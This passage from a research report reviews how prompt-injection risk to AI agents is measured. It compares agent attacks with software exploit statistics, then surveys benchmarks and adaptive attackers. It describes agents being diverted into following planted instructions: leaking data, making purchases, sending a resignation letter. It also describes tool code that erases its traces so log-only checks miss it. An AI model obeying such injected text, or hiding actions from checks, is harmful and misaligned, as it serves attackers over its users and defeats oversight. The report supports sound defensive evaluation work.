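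Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Jacobs and colleagues used networks of sensors, including honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks), which record attempted attacks whether or not they harm anyone. Root Evidence used two lists of confirmed exploitation, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the company VulnCheck. Such lists miss cases. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, but CISA had listed only 12 of them (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The true share of flaws that attackers exploit is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, but both counts put it below one in ten.

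Vulnerabilities often go unused even when exploit code exists. VulnCheck tracked exploits for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025, but CIO Dive reported that attackers used less than 1% of vulnerabilities in the wild that year. Many of the new exploits were AI-generated demonstrations, and much of that code did not work.

AI has also made flaws easier to find, but so far exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery. Garrity counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10% more newly exploited ones. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI help, or 1.3%, so they were no more likely to use these flaws than others. Both figures may rise, because exploitation often begins months after publication. Root Evidence found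 that 30% of the patched flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026 had been patched for more than a year.

### Severity scores and working demonstrations

If attackers use so few flaws, defenders need to know which ones. For years many relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it allows. CVSS does not estimate how likely exploitation is, though organisations have often used it as if it did.

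Allodi and Massacci (*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, 2013) tested this with a case-control design like those that linked smoking to lung cancer. They compared 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit with vulnerabilities from the US national database, a public archive of proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates an attack), and the exploit kits that criminals sell to one another. To make the comparison fair, they repeatedly drew random samples from these sources with the same kinds of impact as the exploited vulnerabilities.

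In the samples from the national database, attackers had exploited 5% of flaws with a medium or high CVSS score (6 or above) and 1.4% of those with a low score. About 92% of exploited flaws scored medium or high, but so did about 76% of the flaws that Symantec had never seen anyone exploit. A company that fixed everything with a score of 6 or more would have spent nearly all its effort on flaws that attackers had not exploited.

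Comparing the three sources is more relevant to agents, because a successful laboratory attack is a kind of proof of concept. Without any matching, Symantec had seen exploitation of 2.1% of flaws that appeared only in the national database, 4.1% of those with a public proof of concept but no place in an exploit kit, and 76% of those in the kits. The share was about twice as high for flaws with a public proof of concept as for those only in the database, but still very low. Inclusion in a kit that criminals sold was a far better sign of exploitation, though some sellers may have chosen flaws that were already in use.

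The data are consistent with attackers weighing effort against reward. Flaws that took moderate effort to exploit but allowed severe damage made up 32.5% of the exploited group but under 8% of the national database. When exploitation was easy, attackers used both low-impact and high-impact flaws. Allodi and Massacci warn that Symantec's records probably miss attacks on specific organisations, so their results apply to mass attacks.

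### Predicting exploitation from attackers' behaviour

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. The original version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2019), used 16 facts about each flaw to forecast exploitation in the first 12 months after disclosure. Later versions forecast the next 30 days and produce new scores daily.

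The third version, from 2023, used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS ratings, whether exploit code is public, whether hacking tools scan for it, and how much people discuss it online. Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on these variables and 6.4 million observations of exploitation, each recording that attackers had targeted a particular flaw on a particular day. They scored it on precision (the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to exploit) and recall (the share of exploited flaws that the model flags). It scored 0.779 on a measure that combines the two, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.429 for the previous version.

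Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways for a company with limited staff to choose which flaws to fix. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing 50.7% of all scored CVEs. That would cover about three-quarters of the flaws attackers targeted in the following month, but only 6% of the fixes would be for targeted flaws. Using EPSS to reach the same coverage would mean fixing 6% of CVEs, and 47% of the fixes would be for targeted flaws. Version 5 of EPSS came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would have scored about 0.025. Version 3's score of 0.779 comes from different data, so the lower scores of later versions don't mean that the forecasts have become worse.

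Empirical Security helps build EPSS, and an outside test on new flaws gave more modest results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each CVE's EPSS and CVSS scores 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% by each score and checked which CVEs CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. Among CVEs published from mid-March to December 2025, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, and the top 5% by CVSS included 5. So many flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that the CVSS count depended on how the researchers broke ties, but no method would have raised it above 9.

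For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, and a different choice among the ties could have reversed the order. These numbers are too small to show that EPSS has lost its advantage, but predicting exploitation clearly remains difficult. In the larger 2025 group, both systems missed 21 of the 40. Fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected reached CISA's list within the period, though that was still eight times the rate for all CVEs in the group.

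A forecast like EPSS for AI agents would need a record of which injections attackers plant and which products they target, and web scans have begun to provide one. Even then, the forecast would cover only part of what determines harm. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not consider an organisation's own protections or estimate the damage from an attack. NIST says that EPSS has known inaccuracies and that lists of exploited vulnerabilities may be incomplete.

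### Where agents differ from ordinary software

Exploiting a software flaw usually requires working code, which takes skill to write or money to buy. An injection may need only a few sentences, like Greshake and colleagues' misspelt prompts. Less effort makes smaller gains worthwhile, so attackers might use a larger share of workable injections than of workable software flaws. How much larger depends on whether writing the attack is the main obstacle for criminals. The recent surge in AI-written exploits has not raised the share of flaws that attackers use, which suggests that finding victims and getting paid are bigger obstacles, but this evidence is weak because much of that code doesn't run.

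An injection can also reach many agents at once. A page with hidden instructions is a scalable attack in Herley's sense, since hosting it costs about the same whether ten agents read it or ten million. Software exploits can also spread widely, but each usually depends on a particular program and often on a particular version. Injections may carry over between products more easily, as many did between models in NIST's red-teaming contest. The attacker's disadvantage is that defenders and rival criminals can also easily find anything that millions of agents can read.

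Software flaws usually have a fix. Root Evidence found that for 81% of exploited CVEs, a patch existed before the first confirmed exploitation, so many victims could have avoided the attack by updating. Prompt injection has no equivalent patch, but a company that runs an agent as an online service can improve it for every user in a day. Organisations that must patch their own machines are much slower. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies that found the typical company fixed about 15% of its open vulnerabilities a month.

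Finally, injections are hard to count. Each CVE identifies a particular flaw, so researchers can calculate what share of published CVEs attackers have exploited. But anyone can reword an injection in endless ways, and there is no natural rule for deciding whether two versions are the same attack. The one or two percent figure for software therefore can't be applied to agents.

Attackers may also get into an AI system without prompt injection. Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products newly found to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. In LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, attackers used two catalogued software flaws to get in, collect login credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. A prompt injection test would not have measured that risk, however well its success rate predicted the success of real injections.

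## Benchmark experiments with fixed attacks and simulated tools

Researchers often measure prompt injection with benchmarks that run the same prewritten attacks on every model, using mock tools. The results are easy to reproduce, but the designers have to decide how realistic the tools are, whether the agent is certain to read the attack, and what counts as success. One such decision can change the attack success rate by a factor of eight for the same agent.

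### How a benchmark run works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office suite with email, calendar and file storage. Researchers still use it. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on it across two injection surfaces.

A run starts with invented data, such as an inbox and a calendar. Some of the data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something, like the body of an email. The tester picks a user task, such as counting a day's appointments, and an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. A program turns the injection task into a hostile message and inserts it into the placeholders.

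The agent then receives the user's request and a list of tools, which are short Python programs that read and change the invented data. An email sent by the agent therefore never leaves the test. When the agent stops, one program checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model to judge the results, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on that model.

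The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, each representing an attacker goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases, including 240 from the office suite (40 user tasks times 6 attacker goals) and 144 from the bank (16 times 9). Each office goal therefore counts 40 times in the overall rate and each banking goal 16 times, a weighting unrelated to what criminals want. Later versions have more than 900 cases.

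In 2024, the strongest version of the main attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, but the rate varied widely. Attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned there. One travel goal, booking an expensive hotel and also emailing out the user's personal information, never succeeded. The agent often did one of the two, which the check counts as a failed attack even if the agent leaked the user's data. All-or-nothing checks like this one therefore understate the harm a deployed agent could cause.

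The 47.7% success rate came from a message that addressed both the user and the model by name, and a criminal attacking strangers might not know those names. Leaving the names out made little difference, with a success rate of 45.8%, but guessing either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The wording matters more than whether names are included. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings and counted the best one for each case, the success rate rose by about another 10%. Real attackers can try many wordings, so a test with only one underestimates their success rate.

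### Tests that skip the agent's decisions

In InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024, the tester gives the model a single prewritten tool result containing an attack and looks at what the model does next. The model doesn't have to plan or find anything, so the test leaves out most of an agent's work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran InjecAgent on GPT-4o and measured success rates of 8.3% for the basic attacks and 3.8% for the "enhanced" ones. They suspect the enhanced attacks did worse because they look too obviously malicious.

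This design pushes the rate up because the model always sees the attack and never has to carry out a long plan for the attacker without making a mistake. The rates are probably low because of the attacks, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider simplistic and increasingly obsolete. A criminal who worded the attacks better would succeed more often, so 8.3% is likely too low for an agent that reads the hostile text.

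Agent Security Bench overstates how often attacks would succeed if agents chose their own tools. The agent splits each request into two subtasks and picks tools for each. The benchmark's software then adds an attacker's tool to each selection, whatever the agent chose, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 73.6% of the time. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the rate fell to 9.25%.

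Most of the original rate therefore came from the test software rather than the agent's susceptibility to the attack. An attacker who could insert tools into an agent's selection would already control part of the agent and would need prompt injection less. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that future evaluations stop using figures from either benchmark.

### Whether the agent reads the attack

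AgentDojo records a sequence of tool calls that solves each user task and puts the hostile text in content that those calls return. An agent that does the user's task will therefore nearly always read the attack. The resulting attack success rate is close to the success rate p in the equation for expected harm, and far above the rate per ordinary task.

Long tasks complicate this, because an agent can fail before it reaches the hostile text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured the effect with StakeBench, a benchmark set in a working mock online shop. The attacker can write only what a reviewer or seller could, such as a product review. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each of 264 attacks three times on each of the four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,168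 runs. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of attempts, depending on the combination.

A smaller experiment varied where BrowserUse started. A group of attacks meant to trigger unwanted purchases succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started at the shop's homepage and had to search for the product first, and 97.2% of the time when it started at the injected text. The recorded runs suggest that the difference came from agents failing before they reached that text. The two rates are consistent with an agent that reaches the injected text in about 73% of full tasks (70.8 divided by 97.2) and nearly always obeys it.

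An unreliable agent can fail a long task before it reaches the hostile text, so a test that starts at that text gives too high an attack success rate for it. A test of the full task counts those early failures, which makes its rate too low for a later, more reliable agent. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents.

The attacker's goal mattered even more than the starting point. Attacks meant to make the agent buy a different product of the kind the user had asked for worked 71% of the time on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. Attacks meant to make it buy another kind of product worked about 30% of the time on both. Attacks with goals unrelated to buying worked 6% of the time on BrowserUse and 28% on NanoBrowser. A benchmark made up of goals close to the user's own would therefore overstate the danger from thieves with unrelated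 goals, such as stealing passwords, but would be about right for the danger from dishonest sellers who want more sales.

### Mock tools and real ones

Tools in these tests range from scripted text to working software. InjecAgent's tool outputs are written in advance, AgentDojo's tools change mock data, and StakeBench's agents click through a functioning website. Some older tests use a language model to simulate the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this in AgentDojo because an injection might fool that model as well. According to *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents in a real operating system, most agent safety benchmarks still use simulated environments.

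Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, used more realistic tools. The current version of their benchmark, RAS-Eval, runs each agent in an isolated container with a working operating system. Web searches and weather queries go to real services, while bank transfers and hotel bookings go to local simulations. A local server acts as the attacker's machine, so the researchers can check whether stolen data would have reached the attacker.

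The benchmark has 800 attack tasks, divided equally among four places to hide an attack. The attack can be text in a tool's output (ordinary indirect injection) or in the tool's description, or it can be code inside a tool or inside a "skill", a package of instructions and programs that an agent can load.

Fu and colleagues then tested how much a checker would miss if it had access to less of each run. They scored the same runs three ways: by observing the container throughout, by checking only its final state, and by checking only the log of tool calls.

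| Where the attack hides | Success rate, observing throughout | Success rate, final state only | Success rate, tool-call log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a tool returns | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| A tool's description | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Code in a skill | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Code in a tool | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |
| All four | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

For ordinary indirect injection, simpler checks of the final state or the log give almost the same attack success rate as more thorough checks. This supports benchmarks like AgentDojo, which look mainly at the final state. But the simpler checks can miss nearly all attacks hidden in a tool's code, because the code may delete its traces before the run ends and the log shows only that the agent called a tool with an innocent name. A test that checks only the log would report a success rate of zero for these attacks when the real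 rate is 100%.

Simulation can also raise the measured success rate. A mock tool may record a success as soon as the agent tries something dangerous, even though the attempt might fail on a real computer. Fu and colleagues give the example of malicious code that tries to download malware with a program the machine doesn't have. RAS-Eval also assumes the user has already installed the malicious tool or skill. Real attackers first have to persuade someone to install it, so the near-certain success rate of the code attacks is far higher than the risk to a typical user.

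Attack success also depends on the software around the model. RAS-Eval runs the same models in eight agent frameworks. With Qwen3.6-27B, attacks through tool results succeeded 72.5% of the time in AutoGen and 5.0% of the time in Hermes. The agent still did most of the users' work in both frameworks, meeting 83% of the requirements in AutoGen and 73% in Hermes. A success rate measured in a research framework can therefore be much higher or lower than the rate in a product built on the same model.

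None of these experiments isolates the effect of replacing a mock tool with a real one, which would require running the same attacks on both. *STAC* (2025), which tests chains of tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful together, comes closer by adding tests on a live file server and a live browser. But the attacker has less information in those tests, so a difference in success rates couldn't be attributed to the tools alone.

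### Diverted agents and finished attacks

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) separately measured how often browser agents began following an attacker's instructions and how often they completed the attacker's goal. The agents ran on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code. The attacker could only create posts, issues and comments, as any user can. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the account. Each goal was tested with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the injection, for a total of 84 cases.

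A language model judged whether each agent had been diverted from the user's task, and a program checked whether the website's final state matched the attacker's goal. Attacks diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of the 84 cases, depending on the model and its setup. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures. It was diverted in 72 cases and completed the attacker's goal in 14 of them, or 16.7% of all cases. One version of GPT-4o-mini was diverted in 45 cases but never completed the attacker's goal.

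Later researchers don't always count successful attacks the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses WASP to test a defence and, to be cautious, counts an attack as successful even if it only diverts the agent. o1's attack success rate is 86% on that definition and 17% on the stricter one. The first figure overstates the risk of theft, because a thief gains nothing from merely diverting the agent. Diversion can still hurt the user, whose own task may go undone.

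WASP's figures may also be low because some agents didn't need to read the attack. One of the GitLab tasks was to post a set comment on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could do this without reading the issue's description, which contained the injection. The paper's revised version makes the right comment depend on the description and replaces the conspicuous default titles with ones that fit the issue. A deployed agent asked to deal with an issue would usually have to read it, so the original version probably understates the risk in this respect.

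### Security by incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand to see why so few attacks finished. In nearly half, the agent's first action after reading the injection helped the attacker. It then often got lost, clicking on irrelevant things even when its written reasoning showed it was trying to do what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this protection "security by incompetence". Most of the attackers' goals took several steps, and these agents were bad at long tasks in general. Without any attack, o1, the best agent tested, completed only 21% of a set of ordinary tasks on the two sites.

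The rate of finished attacks is the product of two probabilities:

P(finished) = P(diverted) × P(finished, given diverted)

Attacks diverted o1 85.7% of the time, and it finished the attacker's task in 19.4% of those cases, so about 17% of attacks succeeded. If a better agent were diverted just as often but finished the task 90% of the time once diverted, 77% of attacks would succeed. To keep the success rate at 17% for that agent, developers would have to reduce diversion to under 19%. A success rate that is low because the agent often fails to finish the attacker's task is therefore a poor forecast for the next model, even if it is accurate for the current one.

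In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack on AgentDojo. In RAS-Eval's tests with the OpenCode framework, attacks through skill code never succeeded against Mistral Small 3.2, but that agent also met none of the users' requirements. Researchers can check whether an agent resisted an attack or was unable to carry it out by giving it the attacker's task as an ordinary request. AgentDojo does this, which shows how often the agent could complete the task under ideal conditions, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.

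The protection has since weakened. StakeBench counts an attack only if the agent carries it out, and even its lowest rate, 41.7%, is well above WASP's highest. The shopping goals are probably easier than taking over a GitLab project, so agents' greater ability explains only part of this. The 2026 open-weight models in RAS-Eval also show how far incompetence has stopped being the deciding factor. These are the results for attacks through tool results in OpenCode:

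| Model | User requirements met under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.0% | 34.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.5% | 90.0% |

All four models are competent, but their attack success rates range from 5% to 90%. GLM-5.2 is clearly able to do the work, so it must be resisting the attacks in some way. Claude Opus 5, which had a perfect score in Anthropic's browser tests, is also highly capable. As agents become more capable, they are no longer protected by being unable to carry out an attack, but developers can build in other protections.

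The ranking in the table calls for some caution because Fu and colleagues developed their attacks by trying them on three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They revised the attacks that failed and kept the best, which may partly explain DeepSeek's high rate. GLM-5.2 was not among the three, and its rate rose substantially when they revised attacks against it specifically. A fixed attack set is likely to overstate the weakness of the models used to develop it and understate the weakness of others.

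### A simple filter and four benchmarks

Fixed attacks also become outdated because defenders can see them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence in which a second language model rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction. They ran the agent on GPT-4o and used the same filter prompt for AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and τ-bench. The last of these is a test of customer-service-style conversations, to which they added attacks that steal data.

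| Benchmark | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The paper's abstract reports perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the results were perfect on only two and nearly perfect on InjecAgent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.3% to how Agent Security Bench counts successful attacks. Several of the attacker's tools are harmless, so the filter does not remove them, but any call to one counts as a success.

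The filter might have succeeded because it is a strong defence or because many of the attacks use fixed phrases or unusual formatting that make them easy to spot. It does seem to be better than most defences. Marking tool results as untrusted data, for example, still left an attack success rate of 41.7% on AgentDojo. The filter also worked when Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran it on older models whose training had ended before AgentDojo came out, so it didn't depend on having memorised the test. When they let an attacker who knew about the filter revise the attack messages, attacks succeeded in 30% of the Slack cases.

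A benchmark is saturated when a simple defence reduces its attack success rate to zero, because it can no longer distinguish good defences from better ones. Two products could both score zero on AgentDojo and differ widely in how well they resist a criminal who writes new messages. The zero therefore underestimates how often such a criminal would succeed against a defended agent.

Saturated benchmarks can still measure how much a defence interferes with ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the filter reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 83% to 74%, and an off-the-shelf injection detector reduced it to 41%. A company might well switch off a defence that blocked half of its customers' requests. Attacks on its deployed agent would then succeed at the undefended rate, however low the defended rate was in the laboratory.

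Benchmark flaws can also distort measures of how often agents complete users' tasks under attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. The agent then failed the user's task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Some checks also marked a task as failed when the agent had completed it but sent an extra message. After they fixed these problems, the share of user tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

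## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter let some attacks through once the attacker could revise them. In larger tests of this kind by other teams, attack success rates have often risen from near zero to above 90%.

### How an adaptive attack works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some hostile messages, scores each by how close it came to working, selects the most promising, and updates its approach before proposing more. For example, an attacker who wants an email assistant to forward files might try eight messages. If none succeeds but one gets the assistant to open the files folder, the next eight would be variations on that one.

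Attackers can adapt to a defence in four main ways. They can use gradients, as GCG does, train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, run a search in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, or rely on human judgement.

Scoring is often the hardest step. An attacker that learns only whether each message worked has no way to choose between messages that all failed. Nasr and colleagues' search therefore has a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that some earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning never succeed against the strongest current models, so they get no reward and learn nothing. A success rate of zero can therefore just mean that the attacker got stuck. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes failed runs of this kind and does not count them as evidence that the defence is robust.

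### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, two meant to stop jailbreaks and ten meant to stop prompt injection. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model as a filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

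Two of the defences that add wording are Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The full results vary with the model:

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 tries per case | Median tries to first success |
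|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The medians leave out cases that the search never broke. The 1% figure comes from MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections, so it doesn't reflect Spotlighting alone. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence helped. Under the search, Spotlighting and PIGuard each stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to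 39%.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. The study therefore doesn't show that these designs are weak, though they suit only some tasks.

Some of the increase in the success rate comes from extra tries, because the fixed attack used one template while the search could test up to 800 messages on each case. Huang's comparison of one attempt with 392 is similar. An earlier NIST test, from January 2025, is a cleaner comparison. Red-teamers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's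 other three settings, which they were not designed for.

### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls before submitting another message. People and the search attack both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

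But most single submissions failed. On one task, 0.4% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, protected by a defence called MELON. That rate counts individual attempts, while the 100% counts scenarios and pools everyone's attempts. Neither measures a typical criminal's success rate. The submissions include those of beginners, and people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions because the contest also rewarded short messages.

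### Developers' own attackers

AI developers now build adaptive attackers to test their own products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. In the test, private information, such as a passport number, appears early in a conversation with Gemini. The user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation containing a hostile message designed to make Gemini send the information out.

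The same message has to work in conversations the attacker hasn't seen, and the attack success rate is the share of those conversations in which the best message works. This setup is closer to a real attack in which a thief sends one message to thousands of people than Nasr and colleagues' search is, because their search tailors a message to a single known task.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. Attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. Adding a warning to the prompt after the untrusted text reduced the success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%.

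Adapting to a defence doesn't always produce a stronger attack. In 8 of 24 combinations of defence and attack method, messages developed against an undefended Gemini 2.0 worked better than messages developed against the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the attacker's scores less useful without making the model much safer. Testers should therefore try both kinds of message.

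OpenAI's attacker for its Atlas browser agent can test a message on a simulated copy of the agent before choosing its final attack. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides that reasoning from users, so its attacker has what the company calls an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders. In one demonstration, the attacker found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but its post gave no success rates.

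The successor to this attacker does have published success rates. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, using about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. A separate experiment tested whether learning from failures helps beyond having more tries. With the same number of tries, an attacker that saw each result before writing its next message succeeded more often than one that made independent tries.

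GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in tasks taken from a public contest. This figure could understate or overstate the success of real attackers. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model may resist GPT-Red better than it would other attackers. On sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only about 50% to 89% of the time. But Wallace and colleagues say the contest-based test overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out the safeguards around the model.

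After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Fixed attacks had largely stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, and by autumn 2026 even attacks from public contests rarely worked on the most robust ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant developers had solved the problem. Their attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can test up to 320 messages on each of 100 scenarios. The table shows how often the attacker found at least one message that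 worked.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

A tester who used only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was perfectly secure. Even the strongest attacker's 34% success rate is probably lower than an attacker with more tries would achieve. It broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the remaining 170, so its progress wasn't slowing down when the tries ran out. GLM-5.3's result is also a reason for caution about tests that use fixed attacks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had looked the most robust of the four models in the earlier RAS-Eval table, with an attack success rate of 5%, though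 that test was very different.

These rates may overstate how often real theft would succeed. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor, and a model that would do that might still refuse to steal a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether models follow planted instructions at all. They also switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with the safeguards on, a weaker attacker with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 cases (7.5%) on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The rate in the table is 99%, but the tasks, attacker, budget and safeguards all differed, so the two figures don't show how much the safeguards helped.

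Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much seeing the target model's hidden reasoning helps an attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, seeing the reasoning raised its success rate within 150 tries from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon, and from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash itself. Outsiders who can't see the reasoning should therefore do somewhat worse than a developer's own attacker.

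Adaptive attackers have had less success against defences that ordinary software enforces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the output. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests ten defences with an adaptive attack that needs few resources, also finds that some defences built into the surrounding system still protect the agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the developers of Progent, a mostly rule-based defence, measured success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. These figures are promising, but Nasr and colleagues found developers'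 tests of their own defences to be unreliable.

### Worst-case and typical attackers

Researchers disagree about how much these high rates matter. Nasr and colleagues argue that only a strong attacker can show whether a defence works. Security engineers traditionally assume that an attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, because otherwise a defence may do well only because the tester was weak. Nasr and colleagues say they are not studying "how hard it is to break any particular defense".

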